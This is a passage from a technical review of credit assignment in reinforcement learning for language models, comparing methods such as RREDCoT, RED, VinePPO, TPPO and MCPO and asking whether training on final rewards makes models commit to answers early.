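Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, give a better test of whether early steps matter more than later ones. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. Unlike forcing an answer, this gives the model a chance to recover. Over 21,238 continuations, early errors led to a wrong answer more often than late ones. The table also gives the rates for cases in which three or four steps of the original solution remained.

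| Position of the error | Wrong answers, all cases | Wrong answers, 3–4 steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 33.5% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 23.1% |
| 75% | 22.5% | 30.6% |

The steady decline disappears when the number of remaining steps is held roughly constant. Jia and Mu attribute the high last figure to the mix of tasks, since solutions with few steps left at that position come more often from hard problems. They consider difficulty the dominant influence but say their samples are too small to control for all three factors at once.

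The differences between tasks are certainly larger. Errors led to wrong answers 3.9 percent of the time on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 percent on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. When the error was a changed number, the rate was 3.9 percent on school mathematics and 64.5 percent on long arithmetic expressions. Jia and Mu also calculate that difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the variation their statistical model explains, but they compare difficulty only with the type of error, not with position.

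In these results, an early mistake can lower the prefix value a great deal on hard problems but barely lowers it on easy ones, where the model nearly always reaches the right answer anyway. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning, followed the errors less often, at rates between 2.7 and 16.8 percent, but comparing different models can't isolate the effect of that training.

Deleting the later text affects the result. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing one step while leaving the rest of the reasoning in place had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. An early step thus has the most influence when the model chooses it, because the rest of the response is still unwritten.

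Editing text may somewhat exaggerate that influence. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compared text edits with replacing the network's internal representation of a step. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the representation changed the answer to the predicted alternative in about 77 percent of cases, versus 9 to 13 percent for replacements at random positions. Text edits changed the answer 11.4 percentage points more often than replacing the step's representation did.

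### Delaying the answer in diffusion models

An ordinary language model can delay its answer only by writing more text first, which also gives it more computation. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the delay from the extra computation, because they start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in any order. The answer at the end can become fixed while the reasoning printed before it is still blank. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common. On competition mathematics with 512 positions, LLaDA-8B fixed its answer before the midpoint of the reasoning in 73.9 percent of responses.

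They then tested whether fixing the answer early reduces accuracy. They turned 640 school mathematics questions into multiple-choice questions and gave the model 280 blank positions for reasoning and one for the answer. In one condition, they kept the answer position blank until halfway through the process. In the control condition, they instead kept a reasoning position blank, one that the model would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer.

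| Model | No delay | Reasoning position delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer raised accuracy by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 percentage points compared with the control. This is good evidence that an early answer can cause errors, because both conditions delayed one position for the same length of time. But reserving a position for the answer seems to encourage early answers. Dream-7B filled the reserved position after less than 1 percent of the process, whereas in free-form mathematics it fixed its answer after 42 percent. The delay may therefore correct a problem that the format created. Yeom and colleagues add that the answer might matter simply because it is an unusually influential token, a possibility their control does not rule out.

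A later answer is not always better. Yeom and colleagues also tried a rule that made the models fill in positions roughly from left to right. On competition mathematics, the rule raised LLaDA-8B's accuracy by 9.3 points with 256 positions but by only 0.4 points with 1,024. Without the rule, the median response with 256 positions filled in 80 percent of its reasoning after the answer, compared with only 2 percent with 1,024. On programming tasks, where the answer is the whole program, the rule brought no measurable gain.

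### A settled answer and a settled value

The commitment point describes one response, while the prefix value averages over everything the model might write next, so the two can settle at different times. In the counting problem with the answer 33, the method in step 4 raised the prefix value from 0.20 to 0.85, although the model did not yet favour any answer. The answer settled at step 5, which added only 0.12 to the prefix value. Exact redistribution would therefore give most of the credit to step 4, before the commitment point.

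If the prompt alone determines the answer, the value is fixed before the first token. No token then changes the value, so the opening receives no credit or blame. GRPO also gives such a response no weight, because every response to the prompt gets the same reward.

The multiple-choice results of Datta and colleagues suggest that this may be common but don't establish it, because the researchers recorded only the most probable option at each cut. Suppose a model that has read only the prompt gives C a probability of 0.55 and D a probability of 0.45, and its first sentence then decides between them. If C is correct, the prefix value starts at 0.55, and the first sentence moves it to 1 or 0. But C was the top option from the start, so the 55 percent of responses that end in C never show a switch. A researcher using forced answers would count all of these responses as settled by the prompt, although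 the first sentence decided each one.

Sampling several complete continuations from the same point would show whether anything after that point decides the outcome, because their rewards would differ if it did. Gong and colleagues used such continuations to check their token weights, whereas the studies in the table of commitment times relied on forced answers or on the probabilities of the possible answers. Those probabilities are still informative. In the grid study, given only the prompt, the eventual move had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 if all four directions were equally likely, so the prompt left most decisions open. The initial probabilities still leaned strongly towards the right, averaging 0.66 for decisions that ended in a move to the right and 0.14 for those that ended in a move up or down.

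The value can also settle before the answer does. If the correct answer is 33, a response may switch between 41 and 49 several times without changing its chance of success. When the reward is a preference score, the answer may be fixed from the first sentence while tone and completeness still affect the reward, so tokens after the commitment point can earn much of the credit.

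## What happens when return decomposition is applied to language models?

Applying return decomposition to text requires a way to judge an unfinished response. RUDDER trained a separate network for this. The methods for language models use the model's own probabilities, a reward model or extra sampled text, and several have raised test scores. Other methods skip this judgement and give more weight to tokens where the model was uncertain, although these may not be the tokens that led to the reward. The papers rarely show how much credit the opening of a response gets, so most conclusions about early commitments have to come from how each method sets its weights.

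### Scoring prefixes with a reference solution

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapted RUDDER to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The method comes from the group in Linz that developed RUDDER. It uses the language model itself as the predictor and generates no extra text:

1. Split the finished reasoning at markers such as line breaks. Then repeatedly merge the two neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy until a set number is left, for example 40. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, so stretches of routine text end up in long segments.
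2. At each boundary, compute how probable the model finds the correct answer if it has to answer there, and how probable it finds a written solution from the dataset.
3. Give each segment the change in the sum of these two probabilities.
4. Normalise the shares, and multiply each token's gradient by its share and by the advantage of the whole response.

With $u_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ segments, $a^*$ for the correct answer and $s^*$ for the reference solution, the shares before normalisation are

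$$\sigma_k = \hat V_k - \hat V_{k-1}, \qquad \hat V_k = p(a^* \mid x, u_{1:k}) + p(s^* \mid x, u_{1:k})$$

The splitting rule combines markers with entropy because some high-entropy choices, such as the choice between two synonyms, make no difference to what follows.

The two probabilities correspond to a model's two options at a boundary: answer now or keep reasoning. The first is a forced-answer probability, the kind used to find commitment points. In the counting problem with the answer 33, it would rise mainly at step 5, where the answer settles. Credit for the decisive method at step 4 therefore depends on whether that step raises the second probability, that of the reference solution.

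The effect of the second probability depends on whether the algorithm adds plain probabilities or their logarithms. The published algorithm adds plain probabilities. If a reference solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole solution has a probability of about two in ten billion, which is negligible beside the first term. Ielanskyi and colleagues also refer to sums in log space, where a long solution would have a much larger effect.

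The estimate is also too low because it ignores correct solutions outside the reference set. Ielanskyi and colleagues assume that very different correct solutions are rare, and concede that the shares could be "nonsensical" when this assumption fails. This matters most for openings. If a response starts with a valid method that differs from the reference, the reference solution becomes less likely, so the opening can get a negative share even if the response is just as likely to succeed. RREDCoT would then train the model towards the plan in the dataset.

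### Does RUDDER's theorem cover RREDCoT?

Ielanskyi and colleagues state that the shares must add up to 1, and cite RUDDER's Theorem 1 for the claim that the redistribution then leaves the objective unbiased. In their main experiment, however, they divided the shares by the sum of their absolute values, which makes them add up to 1 only if none is negative. For example, this division leaves shares of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 unchanged, and they add up to 0.6.

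Even if the shares did add up to 1, RREDCoT's expected gradient could still be wrong. Theorem 1 is about the total reward of a response, but RREDCoT weights each token by its own share, which gives the correct expected gradient only if the shares are exact value changes.

The formula would also reinforce some mistakes, because it multiplies each segment's share by the response's advantage. A segment that made the correct answer less likely has a negative share, and a failed response has a negative advantage, so their product gives the mistake a positive weight. An implementation could avoid this by handling failed responses separately, but the published formula does not.

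### RREDCoT against GRPO

In the main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. The table shows its accuracy on three years of AIME, averaged over eight responses per problem.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
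| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |

Each test has 30 problems, so RREDCoT solved 1.7 more problems than GRPO on one test, half a problem fewer on another and one more on the third. It also gained about two points over GRPO on two other mathematics collections. The results have no error bars, and RREDCoT used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO for the same number of steps. GRPO might have closed the gap with the extra compute. The learning rates also differed, because GRPO did worse at the lower rate that RREDCoT used. The table is therefore weak evidence that the redistribution itself helps.

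A second test compared the shares with value changes estimated from 20 sampled continuations at each boundary. Sampling took about 80 GPU-hours and RREDCoT about 0.3. The two agreed fairly well overall and best towards the end of the reasoning, so RREDCoT's credit for openings is the least certain. Ielanskyi and colleagues suspect that the sampled values are also less precise early on, which may explain part of the disagreement there. The paper reports no other results by position and doesn't plot the shares themselves, so it doesn't show how much credit openings received.

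Ielanskyi and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference solution. It gives each segment a share of the credit based on how much the segment raised the probability of the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The normalisation makes all shares positive. If one of ten segments raises that probability tenfold and the others leave it unchanged, the first gets 53 percent of the credit and the others get about 5 percent each.

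The segment that most increases the model's confidence in its answer is close to what Scalena and colleagues call the commitment point. This version should therefore train commitments more strongly than anything else in the response, rewarding them after a success and penalising them after a failure. A lucky early guess would get most of the reward for its response. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was more accurate than published GRPO-trained models on three test sets and less accurate on two.

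### Reading shares from a reward model

When the reward is a preference score, the reward model can serve as the predictor. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, applied it to every prefix of a response and took the differences:

$$r_t = R_\phi(x, y_{\leq t}) - R_\phi(x, y_{<t})$$

This adds almost no computation, because the reward model processes every token anyway. The shares add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, and the prompt's score is the same for all responses to it. Each share depends only on the text up to its own token, so the reward-to-go gives the correct expected gradient even if the reward model scores prefixes badly.

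Li and colleagues illustrate the method with an early commitment. The prompt asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the response begins with "Yes". Ordinary training would assign the whole score of 0.8 at the last token, while RED gives the largest share to "Yes". This share depends on how the reward model scores a one-word response. Since reward models tend to give unfinished responses low scores, an opening word's share can reflect how incomplete the text is as well as how good the choice of word was.

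RED should strengthen the training of openings in PPO. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and an uninformative value network, a terminal reward barely trains the first of 100 tokens, but under RED that token gets its own share of the reward immediately and in full. The drawback is that late corrections barely affect that token. If a confident first word raises the score by 1 and the last word reveals an error and lowers it by 1, the response gains nothing overall, but its first word still gets a weight of 0.99. A value network that predicted the error would prevent this.

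On a set of general questions, LLaMA-7B reached an average reward of 3.48 when trained using PPO with RED, compared with 1.46 using PPO alone. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model trained with RED to the starting model in 59.5 percent of cases, compared with 33.5 percent for the model trained without it. With the newer LLaMA3, RED raised the reward from 3.97 to 5.63, but the judge's verdicts barely improved on balance, because the win rate rose by 6.5 percentage points and the loss rate by 6.

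One of the safety experiments shows that return-equivalence guarantees little in practice. Training was supposed to raise the average of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. With RLOO, which compares responses to the same prompt much as GRPO does, adding RED to LLaMA-7B raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27 but also raised the harm score from 0.85 to 2.05. The average therefore fell, even though the best possible policy was the same with and without RED.

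Li and colleagues also added random noise to the shares, as large as the spread of the shares within each response, and corrected the total at the end. RED still did better than the terminal reward. Some of its benefit may therefore come from giving reward before the end, rather than from giving it at the right token. But noise that averages zero tends to cancel over many responses, so the test doesn't show how much the placement of reward matters. The main text has no plot of the shares by position.

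### Attention as credit

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a different by-product of the reward model: the attention weights a transformer gives earlier tokens when combining their information. The method, attention-based credit, takes the weights in the reward model's last layer when it produces the score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and scales them to add up to 1. Each token's share is its resulting weight $\alpha_t$ times the final score.

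All shares in a response therefore have the same sign. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a bad passage in a good response gets positive credit if the reward model attends to it. The critical sentence might attract a lot of attention because it is wrong. *SCAR* (2025) accordingly calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance.

Chan and colleagues argue that their method is a case of potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function of the current state to the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. But their function uses the score and attention weights of the finished response, which the prefix does not determine when the model samples its text. The best policy is still safe because the total is unchanged. The expected gradient isn't, because early shares depend on what happens later. At $\lambda = 1$ and before any baseline, the weight is

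$$w_t = R\,\Big(1 - \sum_{s<t} \alpha_s\Big)$$

The first token gets credit for the whole reward, however the attention is distributed. If the first 20 tokens attract half of the attention, every later token gets credit for at most half of the reward. Attention-based credit should therefore train openings faster than the text that follows, just as splitting the reward evenly does.

The experiments included even shares as a comparison. The table gives the average reward during training.

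| Task | Terminal reward | Even shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward evenly across tokens achieved 86 percent of the gain without any information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues required film reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, training on the terminal reward often collapsed, while every version that gave a reward at each token remained stable, including the even split. But on film reviews of ordinary length, the even split did worse than the terminal reward, so the attention weights did help there.

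Li and colleagues did not find the same advantage in their tests. On their general questions, LLaMA-7B reached an average reward of −0.43 with attention-based credit and 1.46 with ordinary PPO. Chan and colleagues do not report in their main text where in a response the attention fell.

### Shapley credit

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It considers every order in which the members could have joined and gives each member the average amount by which its arrival raised the total. For a response with $n$ steps, where $v$ is the value of a set of steps, the share of step $i$ is

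$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \Big[v(\text{steps before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{steps before } i)\Big]$$

*SCAR* applies this to segments of text under a preference reward. *SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mathematical reasoning by rearranging the steps of a solution into alternative chains and measuring what each step adds. Ten steps have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a practical method can evaluate only a small fraction of them. SSVPO also removes steps that receive no credit. Across seven test sets, it raised accuracy by up to 11.6 percent, cut token use by up to 18.1 percent, and outperformed GRPO and VinePPO.

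Shapley credit can differ from exact redistribution when a response repeats itself. In the counting problem, step 5 settles the answer and step 10 restates it. Suppose either step alone would earn the reward. Exact redistribution gives all the credit to step 5, because the expected reward can't rise any further after it. An ordinary Shapley value gives each step half, because it averages over every order in which the steps could be added, and each of the two comes first in half of those orders.

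The two methods differ more in how they treat plans. An opening such as "I will use induction" matters mainly because it changes what the model writes next, but rearranging the finished steps keeps that later text fixed. Once the chain contains the induction, announcing it may add very little, so the announcement's Shapley share can be far smaller than its value change. Nobody appears to have tested this. SSVPO's main results cover accuracy and length and do not show which part of a response received the credit.

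### Sampling continuations

*VinePPO* estimates the value of a prefix at each boundary between reasoning steps by sampling continuations, nine by default, and averaging their returns. Every token in a step gets the same weight, which is the average after the step minus the average before it. The model is not trained on these extra continuations.

Apart from sampling noise, these weights are RUDDER's exact shares for each step. The noise doesn't bias the expected gradient, however few continuations the method uses. Zhang adds the conditions that the continuations must be independent and that feeding the text back into the model must put it in the same state as when it first wrote that text.

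In the earlier example of guessing or working a problem out, the value is 0.5 before a guess and 0.4 after it. If each value is estimated from nine fresh continuations, the variance of the weight is $(0.25 + 0.24)/9 \approx 0.054$, compared with 0.24 under uniform credit. About 22 guesses, instead of 96, would then be enough to show that guessing is the worse opening, but they would require almost 400 extra continuations. Sampling takes less computation later in a response, where the continuations are shorter and the values usually lie closer to 0 or 1.

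Even so, VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed so few rounds that it matched PPO's best accuracy in two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller one. VinePPO and PPO used the same settings and differed only in how they estimated values, so comparing them gives good evidence that better credit assignment helps, and much stronger evidence than comparing RREDCoT with GRPO.

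### How poor are value networks?

*VinePPO* also tested the 7-billion-parameter model's value network against averages over 256 continuations. The network's predictions explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in returns, so it looked well trained by the usual measure. But for most of the training, it picked the best of five sampled next steps from the same point hardly more often than chance. A network can apparently predict returns well by recognising easy and hard problems, without being able to compare steps within a problem. RUDDER had a similar weakness when it predicted the total return accurately but credited the wrong step.

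Both papers that compared value networks with sampled values found that errors change along a response. In *VinePPO*, the network's error grew as the reasoning went on, while the error of nine sampled continuations shrank. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory, and that a longer prefix leaves fewer ways to continue, which makes sampling more precise. Value networks were therefore most accurate near the opening, but this accuracy may come only from estimating how hard the problem is. It does not show that the network can tell a good opening from a bad one.

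*TPPO* tested more directly whether a value network identifies which steps help. The researchers estimated values from 128 continuations at nine points in each response, from 10 to 90 percent of its length. PPO's network correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell between neighbouring points 50.3 percent of the time early in training and 45.9 percent at the end. In one response, the false claim that an equation had a single solution cut the chance of success by 0.99, while the network predicted a rise of 0.04. The test does not cover changes within the first tenth of a response, where an early commitment may lie.

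The remedy in *TPPO* is itself a kind of return decomposition. The network gives every token a contribution, adds up the contributions so far, and converts the sum into a probability of success. This follows from Bayes' rule. In terms of log-odds, $\operatorname{logit} V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}$, each token changes the prefix value by

$$\operatorname{logit} V_t - \operatorname{logit} V_{t-1} = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{success},\, x,\, y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid \text{failure},\, x,\, y_{<t})}$$

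In the counting problem, step 4 raised the value from 0.20 to 0.85. By this formula, the model is about 23 times as likely to write that step in a response that succeeds as in one that fails. Because each prediction builds on earlier contributions, the network can retain information about a decisive step, as RUDDER's memory cells do.

With the language model held fixed, the new design got the direction of change right 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for a standard network trained with the same loss. Yet after training, the two main models' mathematical accuracy was 7.0 and 8.4 percentage points higher than with PPO. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, where the value network provides only a baseline, and the network still finds the decisive steps little better than chance. The gain therefore probably comes more from reduced noise in the weights than from finding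 those steps.

### Weighting tokens by uncertainty

The methods that need the least computation keep GRPO's single score for the response and adjust it at each token according to how uncertain the model was there. The reasoning is that a token the model was certain to write cannot have decided the outcome.

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a token's potential credit by mutual information, which is how much the choice of token reveals about the reward. The token's entropy is an upper limit on this credit, but He and colleagues stress that it is not an estimate of it.

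The credit can be far below the limit. In the guessing example, the choice of opening has an entropy of 0.693 nats but provides only 0.020 nats of information about the reward, or 3 percent of the limit. An even choice between "so" and "thus" has the same entropy but provides no information about the reward.

He and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of token at a time, grouping tokens by high or low entropy and by whether the response had scored well or badly. In responses that scored well, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. In responses that scored badly, training on high-entropy tokens was about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy tokens. These results fit the idea that a model learns little from near-certain tokens. They don't show which uncertain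 tokens led to the reward, and the analysis doesn't sort them by position.

The resulting method, HAPO, gives more weight to high-entropy tokens and less to low-entropy ones. With the published settings, no weight can change by more than 10 percent, so the method can have only a mild direct effect on any opening.

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights much more. Its method, MCPO, weights each token by the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at that position. A token counts as uncertain if the margin is 0.3 or less and as certain if it is 0.9 or more. An uncertain token gets four times the weight of a certain one when the response has a positive advantage, and a quarter of the weight when the advantage is negative. The average weight in a response stays the same.

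The effect on an undecided opening depends on how common close calls are. If a tenth of the tokens are close calls and the model is certain of the rest, an undecided opening gets 3.1 times as much reward after a success as it would under uniform credit, and 0.27 times as much penalty after a failure. If successes and failures are equally common, the model then learns which opening is better about 1.7 times as fast, and learns slightly more slowly at the tokens it is certain of. The same weighting applies to a close call between synonyms, where there is nothing to learn and the larger weights only add noise.

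MCPO raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of competition problems from 29.4 to 36.0 percent, and it beat GRPO with all five selections of training problems. It also beat GRPO in all three runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. However, the smaller model's answers averaged 3,275 tokens under MCPO, compared with 1,208 under GRPO, and longer answers were associated with higher accuracy across the runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that uniform penalties suppress the close decisions that open new lines of reasoning, and that MCPO preserves them. This could reduce premature commitment, but they did not measure when the model settled on its answers. They also did not test giving the extra weight to randomly chosen tokens, so we can't conclude from the experiment that the location of the credit mattered.

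Weights based on uncertainty do little to change a habit that has already formed. If a model guesses immediately 99 percent of the time, the opening is nearly certain, so both methods weight it like routine text. Exact credit has much the same limit. With the earlier success rates, the prompt's value is 0.402, so each guess changes the value by only −0.002. The worked answer changes it by +0.198 but appears in only 1 in 100 responses.

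### What each method should do to an early commitment

The main texts on RREDCoT, RED, attention-based credit, VinePPO, TPPO and MCPO contain no plot of credit by position, so there are no figures for the share of credit that goes to the opening. The closest evidence is the accuracy of value estimates at different points in a response. In the table, "inferred" marks effects that follow from a method's weights but that nobody has measured.

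| Method | Source of credit | Extra cost | Expected effect on an early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RREDCoT | change in the probability of a reference answer and solution | 1.5 to 2 times the compute of GRPO | inferred: favours openings that follow the reference plan |
| RREDCoT with the model's own answer | rise in the probability of the answer it gave | no separate figure | inferred: trains the commitment more than any other step |
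| RED | change in the reward model's score | almost none | inferred: strengthens openings that score well at once, even if later text cancels the gain |
| Attention-based credit | attention weights of the reward model | almost none | inferred: trains the opening faster than later text |
| Shapley credit (SSVPO) | average contribution over rearranged steps | evaluation of many rearranged chains | measured: shorter responses; inferred: too little credit for an opening plan |
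| VinePPO | average reward of sampled continuations | rounds up to 2 to 5 times as long as PPO's, but less time overall | inferred: correct on average, with the most noise at the opening |
| TPPO | value network that adds up token contributions | no extra sampling | inferred: correct on average at λ = 1, with less noise than PPO |
| HAPO | GRPO's score, adjusted by entropy | almost none | inferred: changes the weight of an opening by at most 10 percent |
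| MCPO | GRPO's score, adjusted by the margin between the top two tokens | no extra model pass, but longer answers | measured: answers two to three times as long; inferred: faster learning at undecided openings, little change to fixed habits |

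## Does training on a final reward make models commit earlier?

Training on a final reward can make a model commit earlier, even if every token gets exactly the right credit. That credit depends on how well the current model continues from an opening, so a model that reasons badly can learn to skip the reasoning. In some experiments, training led to answers with no reasoning at all, and in others it led to much longer reasoning with more revision.

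### How exact credit can favour guessing

In the earlier example, guessing succeeded 40 percent of the time and working the problem out succeeded 60 percent of the time. Suppose that working it out involves a second move, such as choosing a method. The model makes a good second move with probability $p$ and then succeeds 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30 percent of the time. The success rate of working is then

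$$0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p$$

The earlier 60 percent corresponds to $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.1$, working succeeds only 36 percent of the time, so guessing is the better opening. Working is the better opening when $p$ is above $1/6$.

If a model with $p = 0.1$ guesses half the time, the prompt's value is 0.38. Exact credit is +0.02 for a guess, −0.02 for the decision to work, +0.54 for a good second move and −0.06 for a bad one. These credits are correct for the current model. Training on them makes the model choose better second moves when it works, but also makes it work less often, even though only working can reach a 90 percent success rate. Uniform credit has the same effect on average, with more noise.

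The two lessons interfere with each other, because a model that guesses more gets less practice at the second move. Let $q$ be the probability of working, and suppose that training adjusts the log-odds of each choice separately. The expected gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \operatorname{logit} q} = q(1-q)(0.6p - 0.1), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \operatorname{logit} p} = 0.6\,q\,p(1-p)$$

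The second gradient is always positive, so $p$ keeps rising, but the gradient is proportional to $q$. The outcome depends on whether $p$ reaches 1/6 before working becomes too rare for the model to practise. The table shows how rare working becomes if training starts from an even split and follows these gradients in very small steps.

| Starting value of $p$ | Lowest share of responses that work the problem out |
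|---|---|
| 0.10 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% |

Both models start out preferring the same opening for the same reason. The model that starts at $p = 0.1$ guesses slightly more for a while and then recovers. The model that starts at $p = 0.01$ reaches a point where it works rather than guesses in only one response in 270,000, and no real training run would recover from there.

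### What would defeat the argument

The argument assumes that good second moves start out rare, that working without them does worse than guessing, and that the model can learn them only by working. It also assumes the model learns the second move too slowly to escape. If it learned that move five times as fast, the lowest share for a starting $p$ of 0.02 would be 34 percent instead of 0.9 percent.

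The argument would also fail if the model explored, that is, tried actions it does not currently favour. If training made the model work in at least a tenth of its responses, $p$ would keep rising until working became the better opening.

A third way out is to train on a mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose the model has one habit for opening all problems, and that $p$ is 0.5 on easy problems and 0.1 on hard ones. Working then gains 20 percentage points over guessing on easy problems and loses 4 on hard ones, so training favours working overall if more than a sixth of the problems are easy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves a related result for a very simple transformer that must find the end of a chain of links. If enough training problems start near the end of the chain, a reward for the final answer alone teaches the model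 to follow the chain link by link, and the skill extends to longer chains. Without such problems, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after training for a time exponential in the chain's length.

Training could also use a different model to measure credit. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that a weak model's own advantages are close to zero at most steps, because it tends to fail whatever it does. Adding them to the final reward doesn't change the direction of the update either. They propose adding the advantages of another model, which they call a prover. In the example, the advantage of working is 0.2 higher than that of guessing for a prover with $p = 0.5$. Adding the prover's advantages with a weight above 0.2 would reverse the preference.

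The choice of prover matters, however. Setlur and colleagues got good results from provers that sample several solutions from the current model and keep the best. At $p = 0.1$, a prover that keeps the best of four attempts would still favour guessing, because it succeeds 87 percent of the time after a guess and 83 percent of the time after the decision to work.

### A test with rare good moves

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a good move is rare. Small language models played text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest 80 percent of the time in most games, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game. The researchers wrote all 9 million games in the training data, so they knew how often the models had seen a player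 switch tools.

When switching was common in the data, training on the final reward with GRPO improved the models' decisions in both directions and did not simply strengthen the habit that usually worked. For a reliable rule, switching after one failure was too early, and its probability fell from 22 to 10 percent. Switching after two failures was the better choice, and its probability rose from 56 to 77 percent.

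The result was different when switching was rare in the data. When models switched in 1 in 23 relevant decisions, 9 out of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When they switched in at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs learned to, and training reduced the models' small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

The expected number of groups containing at least one attempt that switches and wins predicted which runs would succeed. A run had an even chance of success with about 35 such groups and a 90 percent chance with about 80. For a fixed number of attempts, many small groups therefore worked better than a few large ones. With four to eight times as much training, 15 out of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The threshold of 35 changed with the learning rate, optimiser and model size, so it does not carry over to large models.

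This is good evidence that a model can fail to learn a useful but rare move, but it differs from the guessing example. Switching after two failures was already the better choice in the puzzles, so exact credit would have reinforced it, and the runs failed because they contained too few successes to learn from. In the guessing example, exact credit reinforces the worse habit. The puzzles also test which tool a model picks, not when its answer becomes fixed.

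### Premature confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai, Zeng and colleagues make the most direct case that final rewards encourage early commitment in language models (*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, 2026). They forced the model to answer at eleven points in each response and recorded how often the forced answer matched the final one. They called a response progressively confident if agreement rose steadily and prematurely confident if it was high from the beginning. To sort the responses, they used the rank correlation between agreement and position, with a threshold of 0.4.

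They applied this to two models with 32 billion parameters, and another language model looked for flaws in the reasoning.

| Benchmark | Flaws per premature response | Flaws per progressive response |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

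The difference is large only on CommonsenseQA, and on MuSR it reverses at some thresholds. Wrong answers do not fully explain the difference, since among correct answers to CommonsenseQA, with the threshold at 0.5, 12.5 percent of premature responses had a flaw, compared with 3.7 percent of progressive ones. But these figures depend on what the judging model counts as a flaw. For example, one question asks which idea a man named James might not like. The response reasons that James would probably favour a "control model" and chooses a different option. Gai and colleagues present this as an answer that contradicts its own reasoning, although an idea that James favours would be a poor answer.

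They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 as (467 + 524) − 55. At some checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, the model had stopped reasoning and wrote only an equation. This looks much like the guessing example.

When the researchers told one such checkpoint to write out its thinking, it solved 59 percent of 100 problems, compared with 98 percent for a checkpoint that normally reasoned. Its reasoning contained 169 flaws, compared with 2 in the other checkpoint's. By their measure, 55 percent of its responses were prematurely confident, compared with 24 percent of the other's.

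The last comparison is of limited use because, for Countdown, Gai and colleagues compared the forced answers with the correct answer rather than the model's own final answer. A response that never finds the correct answer therefore has zero agreement throughout and can't count as progressive. Since 41 percent of the forced responses were wrong, wrong answers may account for much of the 55 percent.

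Gai and colleagues conclude that training on final rewards amplifies premature confidence. The vanishing reasoning supports this for at least some runs. But the numbers compare two trained checkpoints, so they do not show how far training moved either from its starting point.

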